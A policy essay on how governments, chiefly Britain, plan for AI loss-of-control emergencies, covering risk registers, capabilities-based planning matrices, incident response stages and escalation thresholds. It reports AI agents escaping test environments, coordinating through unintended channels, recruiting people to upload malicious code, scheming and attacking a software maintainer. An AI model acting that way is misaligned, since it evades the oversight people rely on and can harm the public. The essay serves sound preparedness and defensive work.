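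One example in the introduction combines AI, cybersecurity and a skills shortage. AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and severe, and firms trying to hire more defenders cannot find enough qualified people. Readers then consider the consequences over periods of up to 20 years and decide what their organisation should change. This could help a company plan its recruitment, but it would be of little use to a duty officer facing an AI system that was spreading between data centres, because it contains no scenario with a start time, a scale and a list of things the government must be able to do.

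Officials revise the classified assessment continually, but they described the chronic analysis as a snapshot and promised a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could run until 2029.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next national risk register would include AI loss of control. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office on 25 February that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the chronic risk analysis covered it. Jarvis added that loss-of-control scenarios were in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's (DSIT) separate AI risk register, which also covers defence, the economy and society.

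The answer was accurate, but its reference to the 2025 register could easily mislead, because that edition lists AI in a passage explaining why it excludes chronic risks. Jarvis also did not say whether DSIT scores its scenarios on the national scale or whether local responders see them. An owner and a list of scenarios may be enough to begin planning, but emergency planners outside DSIT need to be able to use the scenarios.

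The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) assesses the likelihood and impact of selected health threats over the next five years. The agency publishes it as a more detailed companion to the national register. DSIT could publish an edited version of its AI register in the same way, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. That would let outside experts challenge the scenarios. However, while the national register already includes some of the health agency's threats, such as infectious diseases, it would still have no entry for loss of control.

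The next edition of the national register came out on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks and linked the cyber threats among them to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. The accompanying guide lists the following additions:

- interference in British democracy
- failure of digital systems, based on the 2024 CrowdStrike outage
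- a cyberattack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a cyberattack on water infrastructure
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

The press release also listed cyberattacks on police systems as a new risk, so the two official accounts differ slightly. Neither account includes AI loss of control. The total rose to 95 after the seven additions and the removal of an entry on Russian gas supplies to Europe.

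In the guide, officials again gave the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antibiotic resistance. They also said they were monitoring how AI affected other risks in the register, for example by automating cyberattacks and making them easier to launch. Whenever departments update an acute risk, they now have to show how chronic risks such as AI cause it, interact with it or make it worse. The department responsible for power cuts, for example, has to consider whether AI makes a cyberattack on the grid more likely. But the rule applies only to emergencies already on the list, and doesn't require anyone to consider whether AI could cause others.

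### Two American approaches

The United States was slower to draw up a register of this kind. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on preparedness that called for a national risk register covering natural and malign risks to the country's infrastructure. That wording raises the same difficulty as the British division between malicious and non-malicious risks. An AI system that escapes its operators' control is not a natural hazard, and officials could include it or leave it out depending on whether they think "malign" requires a person with bad intentions.

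RAND had already assessed AI directly in its 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which has a chapter on AI alongside chapters on pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. RAND discussed AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes worse, but also considered the possibility that people would lose the power to direct their own future. Its place among these catastrophes gave AI more prominence than it has in Britain's public register. However, a research chapter is much less useful to a planner than a register entry with a scenario and a department responsible for responding.

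### Acute emergency or chronic pressure

Britain's classification of AI as a chronic risk is easy to defend for most of AI's effects. Job losses, misinformation and dependence on a few technology companies build up over years, and governments respond to them with laws and spending. An emergency committee could do little about them. A gradual loss of control would also count as chronic.

A second defence is that officials prepare for effects that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, whatever the cause. They choose a representative set of emergencies instead of trying to list every one. The new digital failure entry already covers much of what a rogue AI system might do. Its effects include the shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates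 UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. A hospital that has practised working without computers will cope better with such an outage whether a bad software update or an AI system caused it.

That argument works for the hospital but much less well for whoever has to stop the cause. The faulty CrowdStrike update did not block its own removal, but an AI system that was copying itself or disguising its activity could undo repairs as engineers made them. The government would need people who could trace the copies and legal authority to have them shut down, and planning for consequences alone would not show that either was missing.

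The lack of data is a better objection to an acute entry. Any percentage would be a judgement, but it could look firmer than that in an official matrix. The incidents of summer 2026 do not provide a base rate for a national emergency either. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the AI minister's statement to Parliament on 7 September, stresses that all of them arose in testing or development environments, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. In some cases the tasks were impossible as set, or the models had been told that they were in a simulation and still believed it after reaching the real internet. According to Narayan, established security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

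The same statement contains the best evidence on the other side. In one case, hundreds of AI agents coordinated for several days through channels their operators had not intended them to use. In another, an agent broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Some agents tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code. The affected organisations had met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. These incidents do not make a national disaster likely, but they give officials specific behaviour to build a scenario from, which they lacked when they wrote the 2025 register.

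Officials already accept wide uncertainty about other risks. They put the likelihood of digital failure anywhere from 1 percent to more than 25 percent and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic, Infosecurity Magazine reported. They also plan for "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unidentified pathogen. The 2026 guide gives it a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and assumes that up to half of the population would develop symptoms. Disease X shows that officials can plan for an emergency whose cause they cannot yet describe, but it is only a partial precedent for AI because past pandemics make that estimate far better founded than any for AI.

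The speed of AI progress makes the estimate even harder. According to Narayan, tests by the AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were ahead of that trend. If the trend continued, the tasks would become about 4,000 times longer in five years, after 12 doublings. An expert panel could not say much about the dangers of such systems from the ones it has seen. Shortening the period to two years would still leave almost five doublings. Frequent revision would help more. The rolling assessment allows for it, but the chronic analysis, where the government has put AI, does not.

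By the autumn of 2026, ministers were describing AI emergencies in terms that fit the government's definition of an acute risk. In its October announcement, the Cabinet Office named the risk of autonomous systems evading human oversight and warned that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The government had also committed £115 million to two programmes, one on biological security and AI and the other to build response capability for AI agents. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could advance faster than human control, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The AI Security Institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more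 powerful systems. These findings don't establish how likely a disaster is, but they give the government more reason to rehearse what it would do if those methods failed.

An acute entry would also have practical effects that the response programme cannot provide alone. Departments test the country's readiness against planning assumptions drawn from the worst-case scenarios, so the test leaves out any emergency without a scenario. The Cabinet Office is setting up independent panels to examine plans for the gravest whole-system emergencies, and it chooses those emergencies from the national assessment. Local forums also use the assessment, and Wales adapts its risks for its own classified register. When the national assessment omits a risk, each of these bodies has to notice the omission itself.

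The government could keep AI's broad effects in its analysis of chronic risks and give a loss-of-control incident its own entry as an acute risk. Other risks are already divided this way. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are chronic risks, while flooding, heatwaves, drought and disease outbreaks made deadlier by resistance are acute ones. This answers the objection that AI is too broad for the register, but not the objection that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a loss-of-control incident. A wide range and a low confidence rating would at least show that uncertainty, whereas leaving the risk out makes the likelihood look like zero.

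How an AI entry is written would matter as much as the decision to include one. Britain's register listed a pandemic long before COVID-19, but officials based the worst-case scenario on an influenza-like illness, assuming that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. The government has since adopted several scenarios covering all five routes of transmission. An AI entry based on a single scenario, such as a model escaping from a laboratory, could repeat the mistake by leaving officials unprepared for problems with a system that a ministry had installed and come to depend on.

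The Cabinet Office is reviewing the assessment method and will apply the results from 2027. It is considering whether each risk should have several scenarios, which would suit loss of control better than one. A fast scenario might begin with a company reporting that its AI agents had reached outside servers, and officials could score it like any other acute event. For a gradual scenario, officials could use parts of the old guidance on chronic risks and describe a change over a set period, such as a two-year rise in the number of public services that staff could no longer run without an AI system. They could measure that rise before anyone declared an emergency.

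## Working out what a government must be able to do

Once officials have a scenario, they have to work out what the government would need to be able to do in it, such as trace a piece of software or order a data centre to shut down. Planners call each of these abilities a response capability. Capability-based planning helps them choose which ones to build when nobody knows which emergency will come. Planners list what each of a wide range of scenarios would require, rather than preparing in detail for the most likely one. They then give priority to the abilities that many scenarios require or that are essential for responding to the worst ones.

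The method, called capabilities-based planning, comes from American defence. Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, defined it in 2002 as planning under uncertainty for "a wide range of modern-day challenges and circumstances" on a limited budget. One of Davis's examples is an order to halt an invasion. An invading army can cover 40 to 100 kilometres a day if it meets little resistance. To stop it within 100 kilometres, American forces would have to arrive, set up command and intelligence, get past the air defences and attack the advancing troops almost at once. Planners have to check each of these abilities, because the mission fails if any of them does. They specify the result and leave the means open, so pilots might destroy the air defences, evade them or fire from beyond their range.

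Planners who use this method still study threats. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) attributes the weakness of earlier defence analysis more to its reliance on individual scenarios than to its use of threats.

### The American and British versions

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security applied the method to emergencies at home. According to GAO (2005), the audit office of the US Congress, officials began with 15 national planning scenarios. They listed the tasks that responders would have to perform in each and removed the duplicates, which left just over 1,600. They narrowed these to about 300 critical tasks, then identified 36 capabilities that covered them, which became the Target Capabilities List. One capability in the pandemic scenario was mass prophylaxis, which meant getting preventive treatment to everyone affected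 in time to save lives.

The exercise showed that different emergencies demand much of the same work. Officials found that responders would have to perform about 80 percent of the tasks in every scenario, and GAO judged that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to every type of emergency. One expert described the response at the Pentagon on 11 September as five familiar routines: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. Prevention overlapped least, because police and intelligence agencies can prevent terrorist attacks but not hurricanes.

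The choice of scenarios was harder to defend. Twelve of the 15 were terrorist attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Officials left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because they thought responders already knew how to deal with them. Some state and local officials doubted that the list was a sound basis for planning. The department replied that it had chosen the scenarios to cover the range of response needs and had never intended to rank risks. But a team that works mostly from attack scenarios will probably identify many capabilities for dealing with attackers and may miss others.

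The list had grown to 37 capabilities by its 2007 edition. In *A Methodology for a Qualitative Assessment of Target Capabilities*, von Winterfeldt and Mayank assessed all of them against a single scenario, an attack with an improvised bomb. In September 2011 the government issued a new set of "core capabilities", and FEMA helped states move their plans over to it. There are now 32 core capabilities, according to FEMA's *Core Capability Development Sheets*.

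Britain's equivalent is the National Capabilities Assessment. Lead departments check their own plans, and the Cabinet Office then examines response capabilities across government. The 2026 assessment covered 23 capabilities and compared the government's preparedness with the reasonable worst-case scenarios in its planning assumptions. For the first time, a dedicated red team of independent critics also looked for weaknesses in the assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science. The assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office has said publicly only that it is acting on "systemic findings".

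The UK Government's general capabilities for effects common to many emergencies would help in an AI incident, but the government would also need abilities that only private companies have. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Critical capabilities* recommends an audit of which public, private and charitable bodies hold each capability, which would help the government find those abilities.

### Applying the method to AI

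*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026), a paper from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, tries to apply to AI the approach American officials had used for terrorism. It argues that experts disagree too widely about AI for governments to plan around the most likely scenario, but that governments can still agree on what they would have to do in each one. Its example is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would use to stop the model, even if they don't know how likely this scenario is.

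The researchers begin with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. To avoid picking only familiar scenarios, they ask three yes-or-no questions about each class and look for a scenario that fits each combination of answers. For loss of control, they ask whether a few actors or many have the AI capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The questions for the other classes include whether someone intends the harm and whether a human approves the decisive action. Eight combinations in each of the four classes would make 32 scenarios, but they report 28 in one place and 29 in another, so they evidently did not fill every combination.

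Each capability combines a function with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power" or "deployment". The researchers listed 65 and designed a matrix in which raters judge every capability against every scenario. Raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, the rater leaves the rest blank.
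- **Deployable (D):** could a competent government use it in time without having prepared specifically for it?
- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it, or without other measures that depend on it?

They also score effectiveness (E) and externalities (X) from 1 to 3. Effectiveness ranges from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities are the harm that the government's own action would do, ranging from only the money and effort spent to damage that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk. Every scenario has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human existence.

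The ratings depend heavily on timing. Raters break the scenario into stages and find the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could reach its target. They score effectiveness from that point. For deployability, they find the last moment before delay would make the action less effective or more harmful. With the escaped model, that might be when it moves beyond the first cloud company.

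Raters also assume that any capability needed earlier in the chain is missing and that later ones are in place, so that they don't credit one capability with the effects of another.

### A small matrix by hand

The ratings in the table below are invented to show how the method works. In the first scenario, the unreleased model has copied itself to rented cloud computers (S = 2). In the second, criminals use a company's public chatbot to attack hospitals (S = 1). In the third, an AI system has improved itself, has hidden copies in many countries, and threatens human survival (S = 3).

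| Scenario | Capability | A | D | N | E | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped model | Coordinate departments and companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Escaped model | Trace the copies | Yes | No | No | 2 | 1 |
| Escaped model | Cut off the computers | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Escaped model | Withdraw a public model | No | – | – | – | – |
| Hospital attack | Coordinate departments and companies | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
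| Hospital attack | Trace the copies | No | – | – | – | – |
| Hospital attack | Cut off the computers | Yes | No | No | 2 | 3 |
| Hospital attack | Withdraw a public model | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden copies worldwide | Coordinate departments and companies | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Hidden copies worldwide | Trace the copies | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Hidden copies worldwide | Cut off the computers | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 3 |
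| Hidden copies worldwide | Withdraw a public model | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 2 |

Withdrawing a public model does not apply here, because the company never released the escaped model. Officials who could not trace the copies could still order the cloud company to switch off every machine in the affected region. That would stop the model but also hurt other customers, so the cut-off scores 3 for effectiveness and 2 for externalities. Tracing is therefore useful here but not necessary. If copies were hidden in many countries, the same order would miss some of them and do far more damage.

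A government can then choose a decision rule. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule's condition. The conditions below come from Mengesha and colleagues, and the scores are calculated from the invented ratings.

| Rule | Condition | Coordinate | Trace | Cut off | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
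| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Load-bearing | N = yes, E ≥ 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Worst-case | N = yes, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Coordination comes first or joint first under every rule except decisive-only, where it scores nothing. A government using only the no-regret rule would rank the cut-off joint last, even though it is the only one of the four that could end the first emergency by itself. The researchers also give a looser worst-case rule that includes global catastrophes (S ≥ 2). In this example, that rule would double the scores for coordination and the cut-off and leave tracing's score at a third.

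The deployable gate is meant to show which capabilities a government has to prepare in advance. In the first scenario, these are tracing and the cut-off. None of the rules uses the gate.

### What the pilot found

Rating all 65 capabilities against all 28 scenarios would mean judging 1,820 pairs. The team had time to rate 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Its members chose the scenarios and did the rating without an outside panel. They also tried using language models as raters, but say that someone would have to check the models against expert judgement before relying on them.

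In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, meaning the response would fail if any one of them were missing. Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities. The team also measured the gap between what each class of scenario demanded and what a competent government could do without special preparation. The gap was 62 percent for loss of control, 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyberattacks. The smaller gaps for biology and cyberattacks fit the fact that governments already have public health agencies and cyber response teams.

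The pilot gives some reason to think that responses to loss of control are fragile, but the result follows partly from the definitions. A capability counts as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it, so nearly every link in a long chain of detection, verification, legal authority and shutdown will qualify. Real responses may well depend on nearly every link. But the figure of 12 necessary capabilities comes from a few people's judgement of emergencies that have never happened, and it does not show that a government with 11 of them would fail.

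The team also found that most decision rules put the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. If that held for the full matrix, governments could start building these capabilities before they agreed on how much risk to accept. But four of the five rules require an effectiveness of at least 2, so some agreement is to be expected. The decisive-only rule, which requires a 3, produced a different order. Mobilising institutions scored a 3 in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system did so in 32 percent. The existential scenarios also required four capabilities that the global catastrophes did not, all of them kinds of containment.

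These findings are not firm enough to base a budget on. The percentages could change as the team rates the other 52 capabilities, and a different team would choose different scenarios. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers chose the most severe, which tilts the set towards extreme events. They compared the set with the British government's five possible futures for 2030 and found that every scenario was possible in at least two of them. However, the set fitted the future with an AI takeoff better than the one with slow progress. Leaving the scenarios unweighted does not remove this kind of bias, as the 12 terrorist attacks on the American list show.

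Someone must also be responsible for this work. Mengesha and colleagues propose including it in Britain's National Capabilities Assessment and the American Target Capabilities List, but the American list is no longer current. The British assessment is a better candidate, though the government classes AI as a chronic risk, so the Cabinet Office would have to take AI scenarios from elsewhere, perhaps from the science ministry's register. The Cabinet Office could also give the work to the team that will build the response capability for AI agents announced in October, two months after the paper.

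### Choosing what to test in an exercise

Exercise planners should look first for capabilities that raters marked as necessary but not deployable. For the escaped model, the clearest example in the invented matrix is the ability to shut down the machines it runs on. An exercise could have an official find the legal power, contact the cloud company and reach someone able to switch off the machines. Evaluators would time each step and compare the total with the time the model would need to spread to a second company. Coordination, which the raters thought the government could manage without preparation, needs only a simpler check, such as an unannounced call to see who answers.

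Planners can also test the assumption or uncertainty that raters note beside each rating. If a rater assumed that a cloud company would act on a ministry's request at night, planners could make such a request at night and replace the assumption in the matrix with the result. In 2005, American officials similarly planned to have responders demonstrate the target capabilities in exercises and real emergencies, according to GAO.

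If the pilot's findings about loss of control hold, testing one capability at a time will miss a lot. The team that traces the copies and the team that orders the shutdown could both do well in separate drills and still fail together because nobody passed on the list of machines. In the pilot, scenarios within a class also differed about as much as the classes did. Planners with time for two exercises might therefore learn more from two very different loss-of-control scenarios than from one on loss of control and one on cyberattacks. One could involve a single company's model damaging the power supply, and the other AI systems at many companies gradually taking decisions away from people.

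The matrix does not show when in the scenario officials should act. Raters assume the government recognises the need to act, but real officials may have only an ambiguous report from a company and a minister who wants to wait. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left triggers out of their method, so a government would have to set them in its incident plan.

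## AI incident plans: who leads and what triggers a response

An AI incident plan sets out who does what, and with which powers, when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. The British government announced in October 2026 that it was developing such plans for AI agents. China has guidelines for how AI companies should handle an emergency. Officials in the United States and Australia have so far tried to fit AI into existing plans for cyberattacks and other emergencies.

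### From detection to recovery

Somani and colleagues' July 2025 RAND study covered three stages of an AI emergency: detection, escalation and containment. Later that year, four other RAND researchers, led by Benjamin Boudreaux, published *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started*. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) described that paper as a case for urgency with an initial outline of the institutions and governance a response would need. Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, also lists verification, between detection and response, and recovery, at the end. This order closely follows the one the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends for computer security incidents, so anyone who has managed a cyberattack would recognise it.

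Detection depends mostly on developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Somani and colleagues found that outsiders did little to check either. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use, and if a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can modify it and run it without monitoring. The researchers found no agreement on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best.

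The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven possible indicators, among them deception, manipulation and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to do what people want. A company could look for these in its own records, but a ministry has no such records. Chatham House suggests that third parties monitor the outputs of AI systems through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch trading before they inspect a firm's books. This would miss a model that a company used only internally. A plan therefore has to name the people in each company who would notice a problem first and the government officials they should call, at any hour.

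During **verification**, officials would find out whether the report is true, including whether an AI system caused the trouble and whether its developer can still reach it. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and says the response should work even if both are done badly. That would be difficult, because the measures he describes go as far as shutting down national networks, and few ministers would order that on an unconfirmed report.

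**Escalation** means handing an incident to people with more authority. Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety frameworks have no consistent approach to it, and that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and hold regular training exercises on them.

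**Containment** means stopping the incident from growing. Somani and colleagues say ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential but may not be enough. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, and they want developers to prepare fast, flexible measures.

Gruetzemacher divides containment into automatic circuit breakers and escalating steps that people must authorise. Circuit breakers suit accidents, such as many AI agents competing for the same resources faster than people can follow, because breaking the link between the agents should end the accident. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. Responders would need the escalating steps against an AI system that deliberately works against its operators,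 because it will adapt. In both cases the measures become more severe as the danger grows, from closer monitoring and isolating a single system, through national controls on networks and computing, to shutdowns across several countries. The most severe measures could themselves be catastrophic. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could set up circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, while the escalating steps would need approval at the level of national security.

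The scheme's weak point is that officials would have to know which kind of incident they were facing, and Gruetzemacher concedes that he does not explain how they would tell. The evidence might come late or never. His two lists do overlap at the lowest level, though, because isolating the system makes sense whether it is malfunctioning or resisting. A plan could start with isolation and address motive once responders had more evidence.

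**Recovery** cannot begin until the danger has gone. Gruetzemacher warns that if operators restart everything while the cause remains, they return to where they were before containment. After an accident, disabling the mechanism through which the agents coordinated may be enough to remove the cause, but after a deliberate attempt to escape control, it could be far harder to be sure the cause was gone. In a British flood, the environment ministry hands over to the housing ministry once the water falls, which anyone can see. An AI plan would have to name someone to declare a restart safe. The developer's engineers would know the most about the system, but their employer would be losing money every hour it stayed off, so a government might well want its own specialists to confirm the decision.

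### What an escalation threshold must specify

An escalation threshold is a condition, agreed in advance, that moves an incident to a higher level of response. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to design thresholds for when a government should bring in other countries. They belong to the same Arcadia Impact research programme as the team that rated response capabilities. Their questions apply equally well to a company deciding whether to call a ministry, or a ministry deciding whether to alert the prime minister.

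The team reviewed the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, and the incident rules for public health, nuclear power, finance, aviation and cybersecurity. They started with 27 possible criteria and kept eight, which an official works through in order:

1. Did AI play a part in causing the incident?
2. Does a rule exclude it, such as an exemption for military systems?
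3. Is it one of a short list of events that require immediate escalation?
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is that harm on a five-level scale?
6. Will it spread across borders?
7. Will it cause irreversible harm outside the country where it began?
8. Was it a near miss that other developers or countries should hear about?

The official then escalates the incident, sends other countries an alert, or takes no international action.

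The third question matters most for loss of control. The short list covers three events: an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a model that could be dangerous without its safeguards; or an AI system has evaded its developer's control. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that officials should act on these events before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time for intervening is short and nobody can see the whole chain of events. A developer may know that a model's weights were stolen but not how the thieves are using them, while the police may find the thieves' victims without knowing about the theft. If the rules require confirmed harm, the developer has nothing to report until it is too late to help.

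The wording of the condition also matters. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A duty officer would have minutes to decide whether an event meets that test, a question lawyers could argue about for months. Gomez and colleagues want governments to agree on measurable substitutes for such phrases before an incident.

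The table applies their points and the stages above to the escape of a model. The thresholds are invented and only illustrate what a usable rule looks like.

| What the rule must settle | A rule that would fail | A rule an official could apply |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | A serious loss of control | A model is running on computers its developer did not assign to it, and the developer has not stopped it within 30 minutes |
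| The evidence | Not stated | The developer's logs, or a report from the company that owns the computers |
| How sure people must be | Confirmed harm | The developer's head of security thinks it more likely than not |
| Single events or patterns | Single events only | Also three shorter escapes by the same model in 30 days |
| Who decides | The government | The duty officer at a named body |
| What happens next | Appropriate action | The duty officer calls the lead department within 15 minutes, and it opens its crisis room |

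The row on patterns covers incidents that look small one at a time. Gomez and colleagues suggest grouping incidents within a set period if they share a technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, if different models behave similarly, or if the circumstances match, for example because the same adversary is involved. In one of their cases, thousands of uncoordinated users had the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour, though no single image would concern a crisis committee. Loss of control could follow a similar pattern if agents at five companies each got round a restriction in the same way in the same month. Each company would see one minor fault, so somebody would have to collect reports from all five, using the same definitions.

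Other harms have no starting event. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues say regulators would need to establish a normal level for a condition like this and treat a sharp or sustained rise as reportable. A government could use the same method for a gradual loss of control, but it would currently have no baseline for measuring a rise.

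The team tried out the criteria on ten real incidents. They escalated five, sent alerts about two and discarded three. The five included a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool. In the incident closest to loss of control, a volunteer software maintainer rejected an AI coding agent's contribution, and the agent researched the maintainer and then attacked them publicly. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the underlying model, and the team sent an alert. None of the ten involved a powerful model loose outside its developer's control, so the rule for that event rests on reasoning and on precedents in other fields, such as the international health regulations and the nuclear accident convention. The team also made the judgements themselves, and acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They suggest tabletop exercises with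 people from several kinds of organisation as a better test. An inexpensive exercise would be to give ten officials the same incident report and see whether they reach the same answer.

Immediate triggers could raise too many alarms. An official could arguably have counted the OpenAI models that got out of a test environment and onto the internet in the summer of 2026 as having evaded their developer's control. If every such episode brought an international response, officials would probably start to ignore the alarms. But a rule that required damage first would miss the early stage, when a response could do the most good. The invented rule in the table is meant to avoid both problems by triggering a response once the developer has failed to stop the model for 30 minutes. A model might do a great deal in that time, and an exercise would be a good way to find out whether the limit should be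 shorter.

Gomez and colleagues deliberately leave out the question of whether anyone intended the harm, because officials can rarely establish that early on and the answer would not change the decision to escalate. The health regulations likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent fits awkwardly with Gruetzemacher's containment scheme, in which everything depends on whether the AI system is resisting. The two are compatible only if a government first decides to escalate and then chooses which measures to use.

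There is no agreed common scale either. Gomez and colleagues rate harm on five levels, Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes, and Chinese guidelines use four levels. Gomez and colleagues report that The Future Society distinguishes an AI incident, which is limited and recoverable, from an AI emergency, which needs immediate national or international action, and an AI crisis, which causes large-scale harm. Officials reporting a "level 3" event to another country would have to explain what they meant.

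### What governments have

In February 2026, a British MP asked the science ministry what mechanisms coordinated preparation across government for AI loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister there, replied in writing on 5 March. Narayan described preventive work by the AI Security Institute, which researches abilities that could help AI evade human control, and by a funding consortium distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to people's goals. Narayan did not name a plan, a lead department or a coordinating mechanism.

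In the October statement, Narayan said government had to be able to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected, and that it was "taking the first steps" towards this. The National Cyber Security Centre, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and the AI Security Institute were helping to develop the plans. The Cabinet Office added that the work would need new expertise and capabilities. The government had not published a plan by early December.

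The statement names three partners but no leader, so a company cannot tell from it which one to contact. Narayan made the statement from the Cabinet Office, but in March had answered for the science ministry, which then held the AI risk register and is not among the bodies developing the plans. A separate AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance and reporting to the prime minister, directs the government's wider work on AI resilience. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the prime minister had given the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. The leader could therefore be the AI minister, the AI Taskforce, the culture ministry or the Cabinet Office itself.

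The statement does not mention thresholds either. Narayan described plans for what to do "when AI agents cause serious harm". If officials used that phrase as the plan's trigger, they would recreate the problem that Gomez and colleagues identified, and a model that had escaped but not yet hurt anyone would not trigger a response. Elsewhere in the statement, Narayan spoke more broadly of agents acting beyond their instructions, which would be a better starting point for the trigger.

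The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a short section on incident response. It recommended that NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with industry to bring AI into the standards and procedures that incident response teams use, and that CISA revise its cyber incident playbooks to account for AI systems. These recommendations extended existing cyber arrangements but did not assign anyone to lead the response to an AI system acting on its own.

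Four months later, CNAS was still asking for the playbooks to cover AI failures more broadly, and argued that uncertainty about AI made a fast response more important. The government has since focused more on finding out what the models can do. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a classified assessment of advanced AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. That could help officials detect a dangerous model, but they would still need a plan for what to do if it escaped. The Future Society's finding that no federal plan covers this still stands.

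RAND has rehearsed the American decision in a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which Boudreaux and another contributor to the planning outline, Michael Vermeer, helped to run four times. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and had to recommend a response for the whole government. The committee is a natural place for the biggest decisions, but an agency would still need to bring it the problem.

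China has gone furthest on paper. In February 2025 its government issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI security with earthquakes, data security and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that the country needed early warning and emergency response for AI.

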